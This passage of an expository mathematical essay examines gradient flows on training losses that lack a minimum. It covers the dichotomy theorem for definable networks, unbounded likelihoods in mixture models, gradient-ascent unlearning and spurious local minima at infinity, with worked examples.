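(w₁² + w₂²)² = (w₁² − w₂²)² + 4(w₁w₂)²

then bounds both weights. From the start (3, 0), for example, the loss is ½, so the product stays between 0 and 2 and the norm never exceeds 3.15. For nonlinear networks there is no such general argument, and many of their flows really do diverge. A theorem about ordinary training losses therefore has to allow for unbounded flows.

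### Definable functions

Definability, a notion from mathematical logic, suits such a theorem better than analyticity. Some common activation functions are not analytic, and analytic functions such as the sine can oscillate forever as their input goes to infinity. Definability depends on a chosen collection of basic functions, such as polynomials and the exponential. A set is definable if a finite formula describes it using these functions, real numbers, inequalities, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A function is definable if its graph is a definable set.

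The stock of functions is acceptable if every definable subset of the real line is a finite union of points and intervals. Logicians call the resulting family of sets *o-minimal*. The sine function can't belong to such a family, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points. A definable function of one variable can switch between rising and falling only finitely many times, so it is eventually increasing, decreasing or constant.

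Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*, point out that almost everything in deep learning is definable. Sums, products, compositions and derivatives of definable functions are definable, and so are ReLU, tanh, softplus, squared error and cross-entropy. GELU, an activation function used in many language models, involves the integral of a bell curve, so it requires a larger class of functions, which Alex Wilkie proved acceptable in 1999.

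*Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a bounded definable curve always has a limit. A bounded gradient flow would therefore converge if its path were definable, but Bareilles and colleagues warn that solutions of differential equations may not be. For example, x' = y and y' = −x involve only polynomials, but their solutions are sines and cosines, which are not definable over all time.

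Instead, the proof uses a generalisation of Łojasiewicz's inequality that Krzysztof Kurdyka published in 1998. Daniilidis, Haddou and Ley (2021), in *A convex function satisfying the Łojasiewicz inequality but failing the gradient conjecture*, give its history. For a definable C¹ loss on a bounded region, and for loss values just above a critical one, there is an increasing function Ψ such that

‖∇(Ψ∘f)‖ ≥ 1

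Along the flow, Ψ(f) then falls at least as fast as the path length grows, so the path is no longer than the total drop in Ψ(f). Łojasiewicz's inequality is the case where Ψ(s) is a multiple of s^(1−μ).

Without its groove, the Mexican hat is e^(−1/(1−r²)). It is as flat at the circle as before, so Łojasiewicz's inequality still fails, but it is definable. Composing it with Ψ(s) = −1/ln s gives 1 − r², whose gradient has norm 2r, which is above 1 near the circle. The flow runs straight outwards and converges to a point on the circle. The endless circling comes from the sine in the groove, which definability rules out.

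### The dichotomy theorem

Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, combine these results into a theorem about fully connected networks of any width and depth. They assume that

- the activation function, the non-negative loss function and the target function are definable and C¹, with locally Lipschitz derivatives;
- the data are a finite set, or have a definable C¹ density that is zero outside a bounded region, or are a mixture of the two.

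The first condition covers the logistic function, tanh, softplus, swish, GELU, Mish, ELU and softsign, and both squared error and cross-entropy. The theorem then states that from every start there is a unique flow, that it exists for all time, and that exactly one of two things happens:

1. The flow converges to a stationary point.
2. The norm of the parameters goes to infinity, and the loss tends to an asymptotic critical value.

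A number c is an asymptotic critical value of f if there are points θₙ with ‖θₙ‖ → ∞, f(θₙ) → c and ‖θₙ‖·‖∇f(θₙ)‖ → 0. For example, 0 is an asymptotic critical value of e^(−x) because x·e^(−x) → 0 as x → ∞.

The factor ‖θₙ‖ is essential. Without it, every real number c would be an asymptotic critical value of xy/(1 + x²), because along the line y = cx the function tends to c and its gradient tends to zero as x grows. The product of the two norms tends to 1 + c² along this line, so these points don't qualify. In 2000, Didier D'Acunto proved that a definable C¹ function has only finitely many critical and asymptotic critical values.

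To prove the dichotomy, it is enough to show that the flow converges to a point with zero gradient whenever the parameter norm does not go to infinity. In that case, the flow keeps returning to some bounded region, so it has a limit point. By Kurdyka's inequality, the flow eventually stays near that point and converges to it, as in the analytic case. The energy identity shows that the gradient there is zero.

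If ‖θ(t)‖ goes to infinity, the loss still has a limit, because it is decreasing and bounded below. That limit is an asymptotic critical value, because ‖θ(t)‖·‖∇f(θ(t))‖ gets arbitrarily close to zero along the flow. To prove this, suppose the product stayed above some δ > 0 from some time on. The energy identity bounds ‖θ(t)‖ by ‖θ(0)‖ + √(t·f(θ(0))), so ‖∇f‖² would be at least about δ²/(t·f(θ(0))) for large t. Since the integral of 1/t is infinite, the integral of ‖∇f‖² would be infinite too, which contradicts the energy identity.

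This argument uses only non-negativity, definability and a locally Lipschitz gradient. It therefore also covers networks with attention layers, whose softmax is a ratio of sums of exponentials, as long as the other components are smooth and definable.

Kranz and colleagues also show that there is an ε > 0 such that if the loss ever drops below inf f + ε, it tends to inf f. By D'Acunto's theorem, the loss has only finitely many possible limiting values, so we can choose ε to make inf f the only one below inf f + ε. In the two-weight network the possible values are 0 and ½, so ε = ½ works, and the loss tends to zero from every start with w₁w₂ strictly between 0 and 2. Nobody knows ε for a large network, and the theorem gives no way to estimate it. It could be far smaller than any loss that training reaches.

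For C² activations such as tanh, softplus and GELU, the escape theorem also applies. From almost every starting point, the flow then either converges to a stationary point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue or diverges to infinity. The dichotomy doesn't determine which happens, or how quickly. Kranz and colleagues use it to show that flows diverge for polynomial targets of degree two or more, once the loss is low enough and the network and dataset are large enough. When the flow diverges, the limiting loss can also be above the infimum.

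Kranz and colleagues list several limits of their results. The theorem covers gradient flow but not gradient descent or its stochastic version. Their analysis gives no control over the Hessian when the parameters grow without bound, so no fixed step size is known to be safe. The theorem also excludes ReLU, which isn't C¹. The results on divergence don't carry over to losses with an L² penalty, because those always have a global minimum.

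### Direction at infinity

A flow that diverges might still converge in direction, meaning that θ/‖θ‖ has a limit. On the loss e^(−x) + e^(−2y), the flow from the origin follows x = ln(1 + t) and y = ½ ln(1 + 4t). Both go to infinity, but y/x tends to ½, so the direction of θ = (x, y) converges. If multiplying a classifier's weights by c > 0 multiplies its outputs by a fixed positive power of c, the direction of the weights alone determines which class it predicts.

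Kranz and colleagues left open whether the direction always converges when the loss involves exponentials. *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2026) proves that it does. For any definable C¹ function, the direction of every flow moves a finite total distance on the unit sphere and so has a limit, whether the flow diverges or converges to a point. The theorem applies to deep networks with definable C¹ activation and loss functions, and it doesn't require the loss to be bounded below.

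The proof treats the two cases together by using the distance from the limit point in one and its reciprocal in the other, both of which shrink to zero. To measure how far the direction moves, Do and colleagues construct a bounded function of the radius and the loss. This function falls at least as fast as the direction moves, apart from an error that depends only on the radius and has a finite total. The loss alone would not work because the energy identity controls only the square of the gradient.

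Without definability the result fails in both cases. Gruen constructs a smooth function on which a flow converges to a point along a path of finite length while rotating around it forever. At distance r from the point, the flow's angle is ln ln(1/r). The first full turn after r = 1/e ends when r is about 3 × 10⁻²³³, so the path would look straight on a computer. Daniilidis and colleagues give a convex function whose uphill flows, which are the downhill flows of its negative, spiral infinitely many times on their way to infinity.

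## What happens when the objective has no minimum?

The dichotomy theorem in the last section assumes a non-negative loss, and it still allows the flow to diverge to infinity. A loss can lack a minimum because it falls without bound, as −y²/2 does, or because it has a finite infimum that no finite parameters attain, as e^(−x) does. Both happen with losses used in training.

### Losses that fall without limit

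In the 2016 result of Lee and colleagues, "or negative infinity" refers to the loss. They need this phrase for functions such as (x² − y²)/2, whose only stationary point is a saddle, so nothing stops the flow once it leaves. Starting from (1, 10⁻⁶), y takes 13.8 units of time to reach 1 and another 13.8 to reach a million, when the loss is about −5 × 10¹¹.

On −x³/3, as on −y⁴/4 in the first section, divergence does not even take forever. The flow follows x' = x², and from x = 1 the solution is

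x(t) = 1/(1 − t)

On f(x) = −x³/3, gradient flow started at x = 1 follows x(t) = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1, and the flow doesn't exist after that. Gradient descent stays finite after any number of steps in exact arithmetic, because each step moves a finite distance. With step size η = 0.1, ten steps cover one unit of time and bring x only to 6.1. But each step adds 0.1x², so once x is large, each step roughly squares it, and at step 22 it passes the largest number that double precision can represent.

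A Lipschitz gradient rules out this kind of blow-up. Suppose the Lipschitz constant is L and the gradient at the origin has norm G. Then the gradient at θ has norm at most G + L‖θ‖, so the distance r from the origin grows at a rate of at most G + Lr. Solving the equation r' = G + Lr gives the bound

r(t) ≤ r(0)e^(Lt) + (G/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

which is finite at every time t. On −y²/2, where L = 1 and G = 0, the flow attains the bound exactly. So the condition limits the flow to exponential growth, but it does not keep it bounded. The curvature of −x³/3 is −2x, which is unbounded, so the 2016 theorem excludes that function.

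### Likelihoods with no maximum

Statisticians often fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This is the same as minimizing the negative log-likelihood. That loss is never negative for discrete data, because no probability exceeds 1. For continuous data, the model assigns probability densities, which can be arbitrarily high, so the loss may have no lower bound.

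The classic case is a Gaussian mixture, which models data as coming from several bell curves with unknown centres, widths and weights. With two curves of weight ½ each, the first can be centred on a single data point and its width σ shrunk towards zero, while the second stays fixed and wide enough to cover the rest of the data. The density at the chosen point is then at least about 0.2/σ, and the second curve keeps the density at every other point above a fixed positive number. Each tenfold cut in σ therefore lowers the loss by about 2.3, so the loss has no lower bound. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* proves that the likelihood is unbounded for every data set, in any number of dimensions.

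Gradient flow finds these collapses easily. Let d be the distance between the first curve's centre and the data point. When σ and d are small, the loss is close to a constant plus log σ + d²/(2σ²), and the flow gives

(σ²)' = −2(1 − q), q' = −2q²/σ², where q = d²/σ²

If the centre starts within one width of the point, q is below 1 and keeps falling, so σ² and d both shrink to zero in finite time. Starting exactly on the point with σ = 0.1, the collapse takes 0.005 units of time. If the program stores log σ instead of σ, log σ falls at a constant rate and σ never reaches zero, but the loss still goes to negative infinity. Either way, the starting points that lead to collapse fill a region with positive volume, unlike the stable set of a strict saddle.

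The same thing happens with expectation–maximisation (EM), the usual algorithm for fitting mixtures. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) cites a 2003 result by Biernacki and Chrétien that EM is attracted to a nearby degenerate solution and diverges extremely fast. It also cites a 1978 result by Kiefer that one of the likelihood's local maxima approaches the true parameters as the amount of data grows. So the useful model is at a local minimum of the loss, and pushing the loss toward its infimum produces a degenerate model instead.

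Neural networks have the same problem. A deep latent variable model draws a random code z, and a network called the decoder turns the code into the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, from which the model draws a data point. A variational autoencoder trains such a model by maximising a lower bound on its likelihood. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that the likelihood is unbounded even when the decoder has a single hidden unit. Their construction fixes the mean at one training example for every code and sets the variance to

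exp(α tanh(α w·z) − α)

for some fixed vector w. As α grows, the variance tends to 1 for codes with w·z > 0 and to zero, roughly like e^(−2α), for codes with w·z < 0. The model is then a mixture of a spike and a wide curve, as before. Its density has a single peak, at the chosen example, so its samples have almost no variety.

Mattei and Frellsen trained two such models on the Frey Faces images, one without constraints and one in which no variance could go below 1/16. The lower bound on the likelihood seemed to diverge for the unconstrained model, while its performance on new data kept getting worse. The constraint, which only requires adding a constant to the decoder's variances, caps the log-likelihood at about 0.47 per pixel. Stopping the unconstrained model early, when its lower bound reached a computable ceiling for constrained models, worked even better. This was one data set, but it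 shows that ordinary minibatch training can lead to the collapse.

### Unlearning by gradient ascent

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of some training data, the forget set, from a model without retraining it. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction loss on the forget set. This is the same as gradient descent on log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the text to be forgotten. This objective has no minimum, because log p goes to negative infinity as p goes to zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that a model can keep lowering p indefinitely, either by lowering the score of the correct word or by raising the scores of others.

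For a single yes-or-no example with score z, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and gradient flow that minimizes log p gives z' = −(1 − p). As p falls, the speed rises toward 1, so the flow never slows down. For larger networks, *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proved that if gradient ascent drives the loss to infinity, the scores also go to infinity. If the inputs to the last layer stay bounded, that layer's weights then diverge; otherwise, the gradients become arbitrarily large.

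*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on a language model. Llama-2-7B-chat was trained on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, and then had to forget some of them through gradient ascent. When it had to forget 1% of the invented authors, it came closest to a model retrained without the forgotten data at the sixth step, then got drastically worse. Its general abilities also collapsed, and its answers turned into gibberish. Adding ordinary training on the remaining data did not prevent this.

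Their replacement loss, NPO, is

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

where p_ref is the probability under the original model and β is a positive constant. This loss is never negative, and its gradient is the gradient of log p times a weight that vanishes as p falls. On the one-example model with β = 1 and p_ref = ½, the score reaches about −15 after a million units of time, compared with about −1,000,000 under ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for gradient descent on logistic regression with nearly perpendicular examples. The parameters move away from their starting point linearly in the number of steps under ascent and logarithmically under NPO. So NPO still has no minimum. It swaps a loss without a lower bound for one whose infimum lies at infinity, and that slows the damage enough for the method to work. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO combined with training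 on the remaining data was the only method they tested that matched the retrained model statistically while keeping most of the model's abilities.

Other remedies bound the weights instead. Garg and colleagues pass the trainable part of each feedforward layer through a sine or tanh, so that no entry can grow without limit. But a bounded loss can also suppress the forgotten text too weakly. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, tested fourteen unlearning methods and found that fine-tuning on twenty forgotten examples brought back much of the rest in every case. They trace this partly to losses like NPO, which stop lowering a word's probability once it is small. Their alternative continues until the model favours the forgotten answer no more than a model that never saw it does. This cut the average overlap with the forgotten text after such fine-tuning from 0.41 to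 0.18, but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

### What escape is worth on such losses

The escape theorems still hold for a loss without a lower bound, as long as it meets their smoothness conditions. But on (x² − y²)/2, leaving the saddle makes gradient flow diverge, and staying there would do less harm in practice.

For mixtures, the theorem implies that if the flow converges and there are no non-strict saddles, the flow almost always converges to a local minimum. The good fits are among these minima, but the theorem doesn't rule out a collapse or a local minimum in which a very narrow curve covers a handful of points. Avoiding those outcomes requires a constraint on the widths or a good starting point.

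The theorem is useless for gradient ascent. The best model in the 1% task was an intermediate point on the way to collapse, with no special property visible in the gradient or the Hessian, so results about where a flow ends can't identify it. Zhang and colleagues point out that stopping early is hard in practice because the right time to stop varies between cases without a clear pattern.

### An infimum at infinity

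The other kind of loss is bounded below but never reaches its infimum. The standard example is log(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic loss, which is gradient ascent's log p with the sign reversed. Its infimum is 0. The flow is x' = 1/(1 + eˣ), and separating the variables gives

x + eˣ = t + x₀ + e^(x₀)

For large t, eˣ is about t, so x grows like log t and the loss falls like 1/t, as on e^(−x). From x = 0:

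| t | x | loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.00010 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0000010 |

This loss is convex and its gradient is Lipschitz with constant ¼. It has no stationary points, so it satisfies the strict saddle property vacuously. Gradient descent on it neither converges to a local minimiser nor sends the loss to negative infinity, so the claim in Lee and colleagues' introduction that gradient descent almost surely does one or the other is false as stated. Their formal theorem still holds because it assumes that the iterates have a limit. Panageas and Piliouras make the same assumption in their corollary.

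This loss still tends to its infimum, which is as good as a minimum for most practical purposes. To allow for this outcome, a theorem about reaching a global minimum has to state that the loss converges to its infimum, rather than that the parameters converge.

### Classification

The logistic loss of a linear classifier has no minimum when the classifier can get every training example right. With labels yᵢ = ±1 and scores sᵢ = yᵢ θ·xᵢ, where a positive score means a correct answer, the loss is the sum of log(1 + e^(−sᵢ)) over the examples. If the data are separable, some vector u gives every example a positive score. Moving θ in the direction of u always lowers the loss, so there are no stationary points. The loss approaches zero as θ moves to infinity in that direction, but no finite θ attains zero.

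The argument also works for a deep network with a linear last layer trained with cross-entropy. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the last layer by c multiplies every output by c, and the loss tends to zero as c grows but never reaches it. The loss therefore has no minimum.

The norm of the weights diverges, but their direction, which determines the predictions, converges. In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that for separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, the weight vector of length 1 that makes the lowest score as high as possible. Each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−sᵢ), so as the weights grow, the examples with the lowest scores dominate the gradient and descent mainly raises those scores.

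The loss e^(−x) + e^(−2y) from the last section shows this exactly. It is the exponential loss for the two examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), and it behaves like the logistic loss at high scores. The flow's direction tends to (2, 1)/√5, where both scores equal 0.89. In the direction (1, 1)/√2, the lower score would be 0.71. Convergence is very slow: starting from the origin, y/x is still 0.55 after a million units of time, compared with its limit of 0.5.

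Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to homogeneous networks in 2020. They showed that once the loss is low enough, the norm of the weights goes to infinity, and every limit point of their direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved the same year that the direction converges. But satisfying first-order conditions doesn't guarantee a maximum margin, just as a zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum of an ordinary loss. In 2022 Gal Vardi, Ohad Shamir and Nathan Srebro showed that the limiting direction may not even be a local maximum of the margin. So even after we know what happens to the loss, we still have to ask whether training finds an optimal direction.

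### Regression

Squared error can lack a minimum even when the network's outputs stay bounded, because the weights may have to diverge to approach the best fit. Consider a single logistic neuron, c + v/(1 + e^(−wx−b)), fitted to the targets 0, 1 and 0 at x = −1, 0 and 1. Its output rises everywhere, falls everywhere or is constant. The best fit that never falls is 0, ½, ½, with a total squared error of ½. But a rising output can't take the same value at x = 0 and x = 1, so the neuron only approaches this fit as w goes to infinity. Falling outputs do no better, and the best constant has an error of ⅔. The infimum is therefore ½, and no parameters attain it.

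Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022), in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, studied networks with one input and one hidden layer. For tanh, softplus, the logistic function and several other activations, they found polynomial targets for which the loss has no minimum whenever the network has at least two hidden neurons. They also proved that in these cases, whatever the training algorithm, the parameters must go to infinity if the loss tends to its infimum. If the parameters instead kept returning to a bounded region, they would have a limit point. By continuity, the loss there would equal the infimum, making the point a minimum, which contradicts the fact that the loss has none.

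Kranz and colleagues extended this to deep networks with any number of inputs and to every polynomial target of degree two or more. Their theorem covers the activations listed for the dichotomy theorem, except ELU and softsign, which are not analytic.

The first half is that the infimum is zero if one hidden layer is wide enough and the others aren't too narrow. For the target x², two softplus neurons are enough. Write ψ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) and consider

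(4/h²) · [ψ(hx) + ψ(−hx) − 2 log 2]

For small h this is about x² − h²x⁴/24. With h = 0.1, the error on the interval from −1 to 1 is at most about 0.0004, and the output weights are 400. With h = 0.01, the error is a hundred times smaller and the output weights are 40,000. The neurons magnify a tiny, nearly parabolic piece of the softplus curve. A perfect fit would need infinitely large output weights. For higher degrees, the network magnifies higher terms of the Taylor series in the same way.

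The second half is that the loss is never exactly zero. The output of such a network grows at most linearly with the size of the input, while the polynomial grows faster in some direction, so no network equals the polynomial everywhere. Since both functions are analytic, they can't agree on any region with positive volume either, so the loss is positive when the data come from a continuous density.

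A finite data set is harder to handle because a network could match the polynomial at just those points. For one input, definability limits the number of points where the two can agree, and the same limit holds for all parameter values, so no network can exactly fit a data set larger than this limit. For m inputs, Kranz and colleagues count dimensions. The data sets of N points that some network with d parameters fits exactly form a set of dimension at most d + (m − 1)N. When N is larger than d, this is less than mN, the dimension of the space of all such data sets, so almost every data set with more points than the network has parameters is impossible to fit exactly.

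A network with one hidden layer of N neurons and one of these activations can fit any N distinct points exactly at finite weights, so its loss has a minimum. The theorem therefore applies to networks that are small relative to their data, and does not cover many of the large networks that people train to zero error.

Together with the dichotomy theorem, the two halves show that for some ε > 0, every flow whose loss ever drops below ε sends the loss to zero and the parameters to infinity. Kranz and colleagues introduce this result by writing that the flow "almost always diverges", which is more than they prove, because a flow that starts above ε might converge to a stationary point with positive loss.

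### ReLU networks

The objective can have a minimum when the network uses ReLUs. Gallon and colleagues cite an earlier proof that for a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of any width, the squared error on an interval has a global minimum for every Lipschitz target. The magnification trick fails because a ReLU looks the same at every scale. Its graph is made of straight pieces, and zooming in on one gives another straight piece.

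Two ReLU neurons can produce a jump in the limit of infinite weights. On the interval from 0 to 1, let the target be 0 up to ½ and 1 afterwards. A ramp that starts at ½ and rises from 0 to 1 with slope k has a squared error of 1/(3k), so the infimum, approached as k grows, is zero. No ReLU network attains it, because ReLU networks are continuous. Gallon and colleagues proved that for this target every stationary point has a loss above some positive threshold, and that every gradient flow whose loss starts below the threshold diverges.

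They conclude that piecewise linear activations are superior in terms of the existence of minima. This advantage is narrow because a minimum may exist but be hard for the flow to reach, and a network whose weights slowly diverge can fit x² far more accurately than a ReLU network of the same size at its minimum.

### Growing norms in experiments

Kranz and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers on polynomials of one, two and four variables, using five activation functions and 20 random starts for each. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, for all three polynomials, and stochastic gradient descent for the one-variable polynomial as well. The networks had fewer than 1,800 parameters and the training sets had 10,000 points, so the second half of the theorem applies to almost every such data set. The four-variable network is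 much too narrow for the first half, though Kranz and colleagues note that their width condition is a worst case. In every experiment the norm of the parameters grew as the loss fell, without special effort to start at a low loss.

They then tested three more realistic tasks, with five random starts each: approximating the solutions of two differential equations with ten input variables, and classifying MNIST digits. The norms grew in these tasks too. But only one of them, the Black–Scholes equation for pricing options, tests a regression target outside the theorem. The other equation is the heat equation with starting value ‖x‖², whose solution is ‖x‖² plus a term that depends only on time, which is again a polynomial of degree two. For MNIST they used cross-entropy, which has no minimum if the network can classify every training image correctly, whatever the activation function.

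A finite run also can't show that the norm goes to infinity. The loss e^(−x) + 10⁻⁹x has a minimum at x = 20.7, whereas e^(−x) has none. After a million units of time, the gradient flows on these two losses from x = 0 are about 0.0005 apart, and the first begins to level off only after about a billion units. So the growth in these experiments is consistent with the parameters either diverging or heading for a distant minimum. Kranz and colleagues also plot averages over the random starts, which could hide a few runs that settled at a finite point. The theorem is the evidence that the norm diverges for polynomial targets, and the experiments show that the growth starts early enough to notice.

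## Can the flow run to infinity while the loss stays above its infimum?

It can, even if every saddle is strict and the loss has no spurious local minima. The dichotomy theorem says that the loss of a diverging flow tends to an asymptotic critical value, and a loss can have several of these. Josz and Li use a function of one variable as a simple example:

f(x) = x²(1 + x²)/(1 + x⁴)

This function has its minimum, 0, at x = 0. It rises to maxima of height 1.21 at x = ±1.55 and then falls towards 1 on both sides. Maxima count as strict saddles here, so the function has the strict saddle property. Its only local minimum is also global. But a flow that starts at |x| > 1.55 goes to infinity while its loss falls towards 1. This happens with probability 12% if the starting point is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

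### One neuron and two data points

A tiny neural network behaves the same way. Josz and Li plot the loss of a single sigmoid neuron whose output is w₂σ(w₁x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its targets are 1 at x = 1 and −3 at x = −1, so the loss is

f(w₁, w₂) = ½[(w₂σ(w₁) − 1)² + (w₂σ(−w₁) + 3)²]

Since σ is always positive, both outputs have the same sign as w₂. The targets have opposite signs, so the network can't fit both.

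Write s for σ(w₁), so that σ(−w₁) = 1 − s, and write r₁ = w₂s − 1 and r₂ = w₂(1 − s) + 3 for the two errors. Then

∂f/∂w₁ = w₂ s(1 − s)(r₁ − r₂)

∂f/∂w₂ = s r₁ + (1 − s) r₂

At a stationary point, either w₂ = 0 or r₁ = r₂. If the errors were equal, the second line would equal their common value, so both would have to be zero, which is impossible. So w₂ = 0, the errors are −1 and 3, and the second line becomes 3 − 4s = 0. This gives s = ¾ and w₁ = ln 3 (about 1.10), where the loss is 5. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 9/8 and −½, so the only stationary point of this loss is a strict saddle.

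The loss is half the squared distance from the pair of outputs to the pair of targets, (1, −3). The two outputs are both positive, both negative or both zero. The closest that negative outputs can get to the targets is (0, −3), and the closest that positive ones can get is (1, 0). The network approaches both points only as w₁ diverges:

| Parameters | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
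| w₁ → −∞, w₂ → −3 | 0 | −3 | 0.5 |
| w₁ = ln 3, w₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| w₁ → ∞, w₂ → 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |

The infimum is therefore 0.5. The outputs can go from positive to negative only if w₂ passes through zero, where the loss is 5 for every w₁. The loss never rises along the flow, so once it is below 5, the sign of w₂ can't change.

Suppose the loss is below 5 and w₂ is positive. Since r₁² + r₂² is below 10 and r₁ + r₂ = w₂ + 2, w₂ must be below 2.5. Then r₁ − r₂ = w₂(2s − 1) − 4 is negative, so w₁ always increases. It goes to infinity, because a bounded flow would have a stationary limit point, and there is none with a loss below 5. As w₁ grows, s tends to 1 and the equation for w₂ approaches w₂' = 1 − w₂. So w₂ tends to 1 and the loss tends to 4.5, nine times the infimum.

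The escape theorem still holds for this loss. Almost every flow avoids the saddle and ends at either 0.5 or 4.5, each of which attracts an open set of starting points. Along the line w₂ = 0, flows that start to the left of the saddle end at 0.5 and those that start to the right end at 4.5. If w₂ starts at zero and w₁ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, 14% of runs end at 4.5.

You cannot tell from the loss curves which kind of run it is. For large t, the loss is about 0.5 + 1/t on one side and 4.5 + 1/t on the other. In both cases, |w₁| grows like ln(3t). After 1,000 units of time, |w₁| is about 8 and the loss is within about 0.001 of its limit.

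This can't be detected from derivatives either. On the bad side at w₁ = 10, the gradient norm is about 0.00014 and both curvatures are positive. For any ε, all points far enough along the path are ε-second-order stationary, so perturbed gradient descent could return one of them. A small random perturbation would not help, because the loss must rise by almost 0.5 to reach the other side.

This doesn't contradict the result of Kranz and colleagues that flows with a low enough loss always reach the infimum. Here "low enough" means below 4.5, since only a network with negative w₂ can have a loss that low. In a similar example by Josz and Li, with targets 1 and −1, the parameters still diverge, but by symmetry both sides lead to the same loss, the infimum. So divergence alone doesn't show that training has failed.

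### A matrix with a missing entry

The second example from Josz and Li has global minima at finite points. The task is to fill in a 2×2 matrix from three known entries, all equal to 1, by writing it as a matrix of rank one. The entry in row i and column j is xᵢyⱼ, and the entry x₁y₂ is unknown. The loss is

f = (x₁y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₂ − 1)²

The loss is zero when x₁ = x₂ = t and y₁ = y₂ = 1/t for any nonzero t. All other stationary points are strict saddles, with loss 2 or 3, so this loss also has the strict saddle property and no spurious local minima. But when Josz and Li ran gradient descent with step size 0.01 from ten random starts in the cube [−1, 1]⁴, three runs got stuck.

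If x₂ = 0, the last two terms are each 1, and if y₁ = 0, the first two terms are each 1, so the loss is at least 2 in either case. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so once the loss is below 2, neither x₂ nor y₁ can change sign. If their product is negative then, it stays negative, and the middle term stays above 1 forever.

Take the start x = (2, −½), y = (½, −2). The three products are 1, −¼ and 1, so the loss is 1.5625, and from here it can never reach 1. It can't end at a stationary point either, because these have losses of 0, 2 and 3. To see where it goes, note that the start satisfies y₂ = −x₁ and x₂ = −y₁, and a symmetry of the loss preserves both relations along the flow. With p = x₁ and q = y₁, the loss reduces to

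2(pq − 1)² + (q² + 1)²

and the flow is

p' = 2(1 − pq)q

q' = 2(1 − pq)p − 2q(q² + 1)

pq starts at 1 and is decreasing whenever it equals 1, so it never exceeds 1 and p never decreases. If p stayed bounded, the whole flow would be bounded and would have a stationary limit point with a loss between 1 and 2, but no such point exists. So p goes to infinity and, since pq ≤ 1, q goes to zero. The first term of q' then quickly pushes pq back towards 1, and the loss tends to 1.

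For large t, p is about (8t)^(1/4) and the loss is about 1 + 1/√(2t). At t = 1,000,000, p is only about 53 and the loss is about 1.0007.

The flow diverges because the missing entry x₁y₂ does. In a matrix of rank one, x₁y₁ · x₂y₂ = x₂y₁ · x₁y₂. The flow pushes the left side towards 1 and x₂y₁ towards 0 from below, so x₁y₂ has to go to −∞, although its correct value is 1. The loss does not depend directly on x₁y₂, so it does not penalize its divergence.

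### Defining the trap

Researchers noticed this problem in binary classification in the mid-1990s and called it an attractor at infinity. Josz and Li give a general definition. A closed, nonempty set S is a *setwise local minimum* if some open set U contains S and the loss at every point of U outside S is at least as high as at every point of S. S is spurious if the infimum of the loss over S is above the global infimum. A *spurious local minimum at infinity* is a spurious setwise local minimum that is unbounded.

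In the one-neuron example, let U be the half-plane w₂ > 0, and let S be the set of points in U where the loss is at most 4.9. S is unbounded, the infimum of the loss on S is 4.5, and the flow can't leave S because the loss would have to rise.

The definition of a spurious local minimum at infinity also covers flat regions. For example, the loss (x₂ max{x₁, 0} − 1)² of a small ReLU network has zero gradient wherever x₁ < 0, so a flow that starts there stays where it is, with a loss of 1. The half-plane x₁ ≤ −1 meets the definition, even though the parameters don't diverge there.

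A coercive loss has no spurious local minima at infinity, because a region with bounded loss is then bounded. Most training losses are not coercive, so Josz and Li prove a theorem with weaker assumptions. The loss must

- be bounded below and locally Lipschitz;
- satisfy a chain rule, so that the loss falls along the flow at the expected rate even if it has kinks;
- have finitely many critical values;
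- have a bounded flow from every start.

By the theorem, if such a loss has no spurious local minimum, it also has no spurious setwise local minimum, bounded or unbounded. The converse holds because every local minimum is a setwise local minimum made up of one point. Definable functions always satisfy the chain rule and have finitely many critical values, so in practice the main task is to show that flows are bounded.

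The proof is by contradiction:

1. Take a set S that traps the flow. If S has an interior, a flow that starts there stays in S. Since it is also bounded, it has a limit point, which is stationary. So S contains a stationary point.
2. There are finitely many critical values, so some stationary point in S has the lowest loss of all those in S.
3. If that point is a local minimum, it is global by assumption, and S isn't spurious.
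4. If it isn't a local minimum, S contains points with a lower loss. Cutting S off at a slightly lower level gives a smaller set that also traps the flow but has no stationary points, which contradicts step 1.

If S has no interior, the loss is constant on it, so its points are ordinary local minima.

Both of the last two assumptions are necessary. The three examples above show that the flows must be bounded. To show why the number of critical values matters, Josz and Li construct a function of one variable that descends towards −3 in infinitely many flat steps and has its global minimum, −8, elsewhere. Every flow on the staircase stops at the next step, so all flows are bounded, but the staircase is a spurious local minimum at infinity.

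Using this theorem, Josz and Li show that several problems have no spurious local minima at infinity:

- Deep linear networks with squared error, for any widths and any data.
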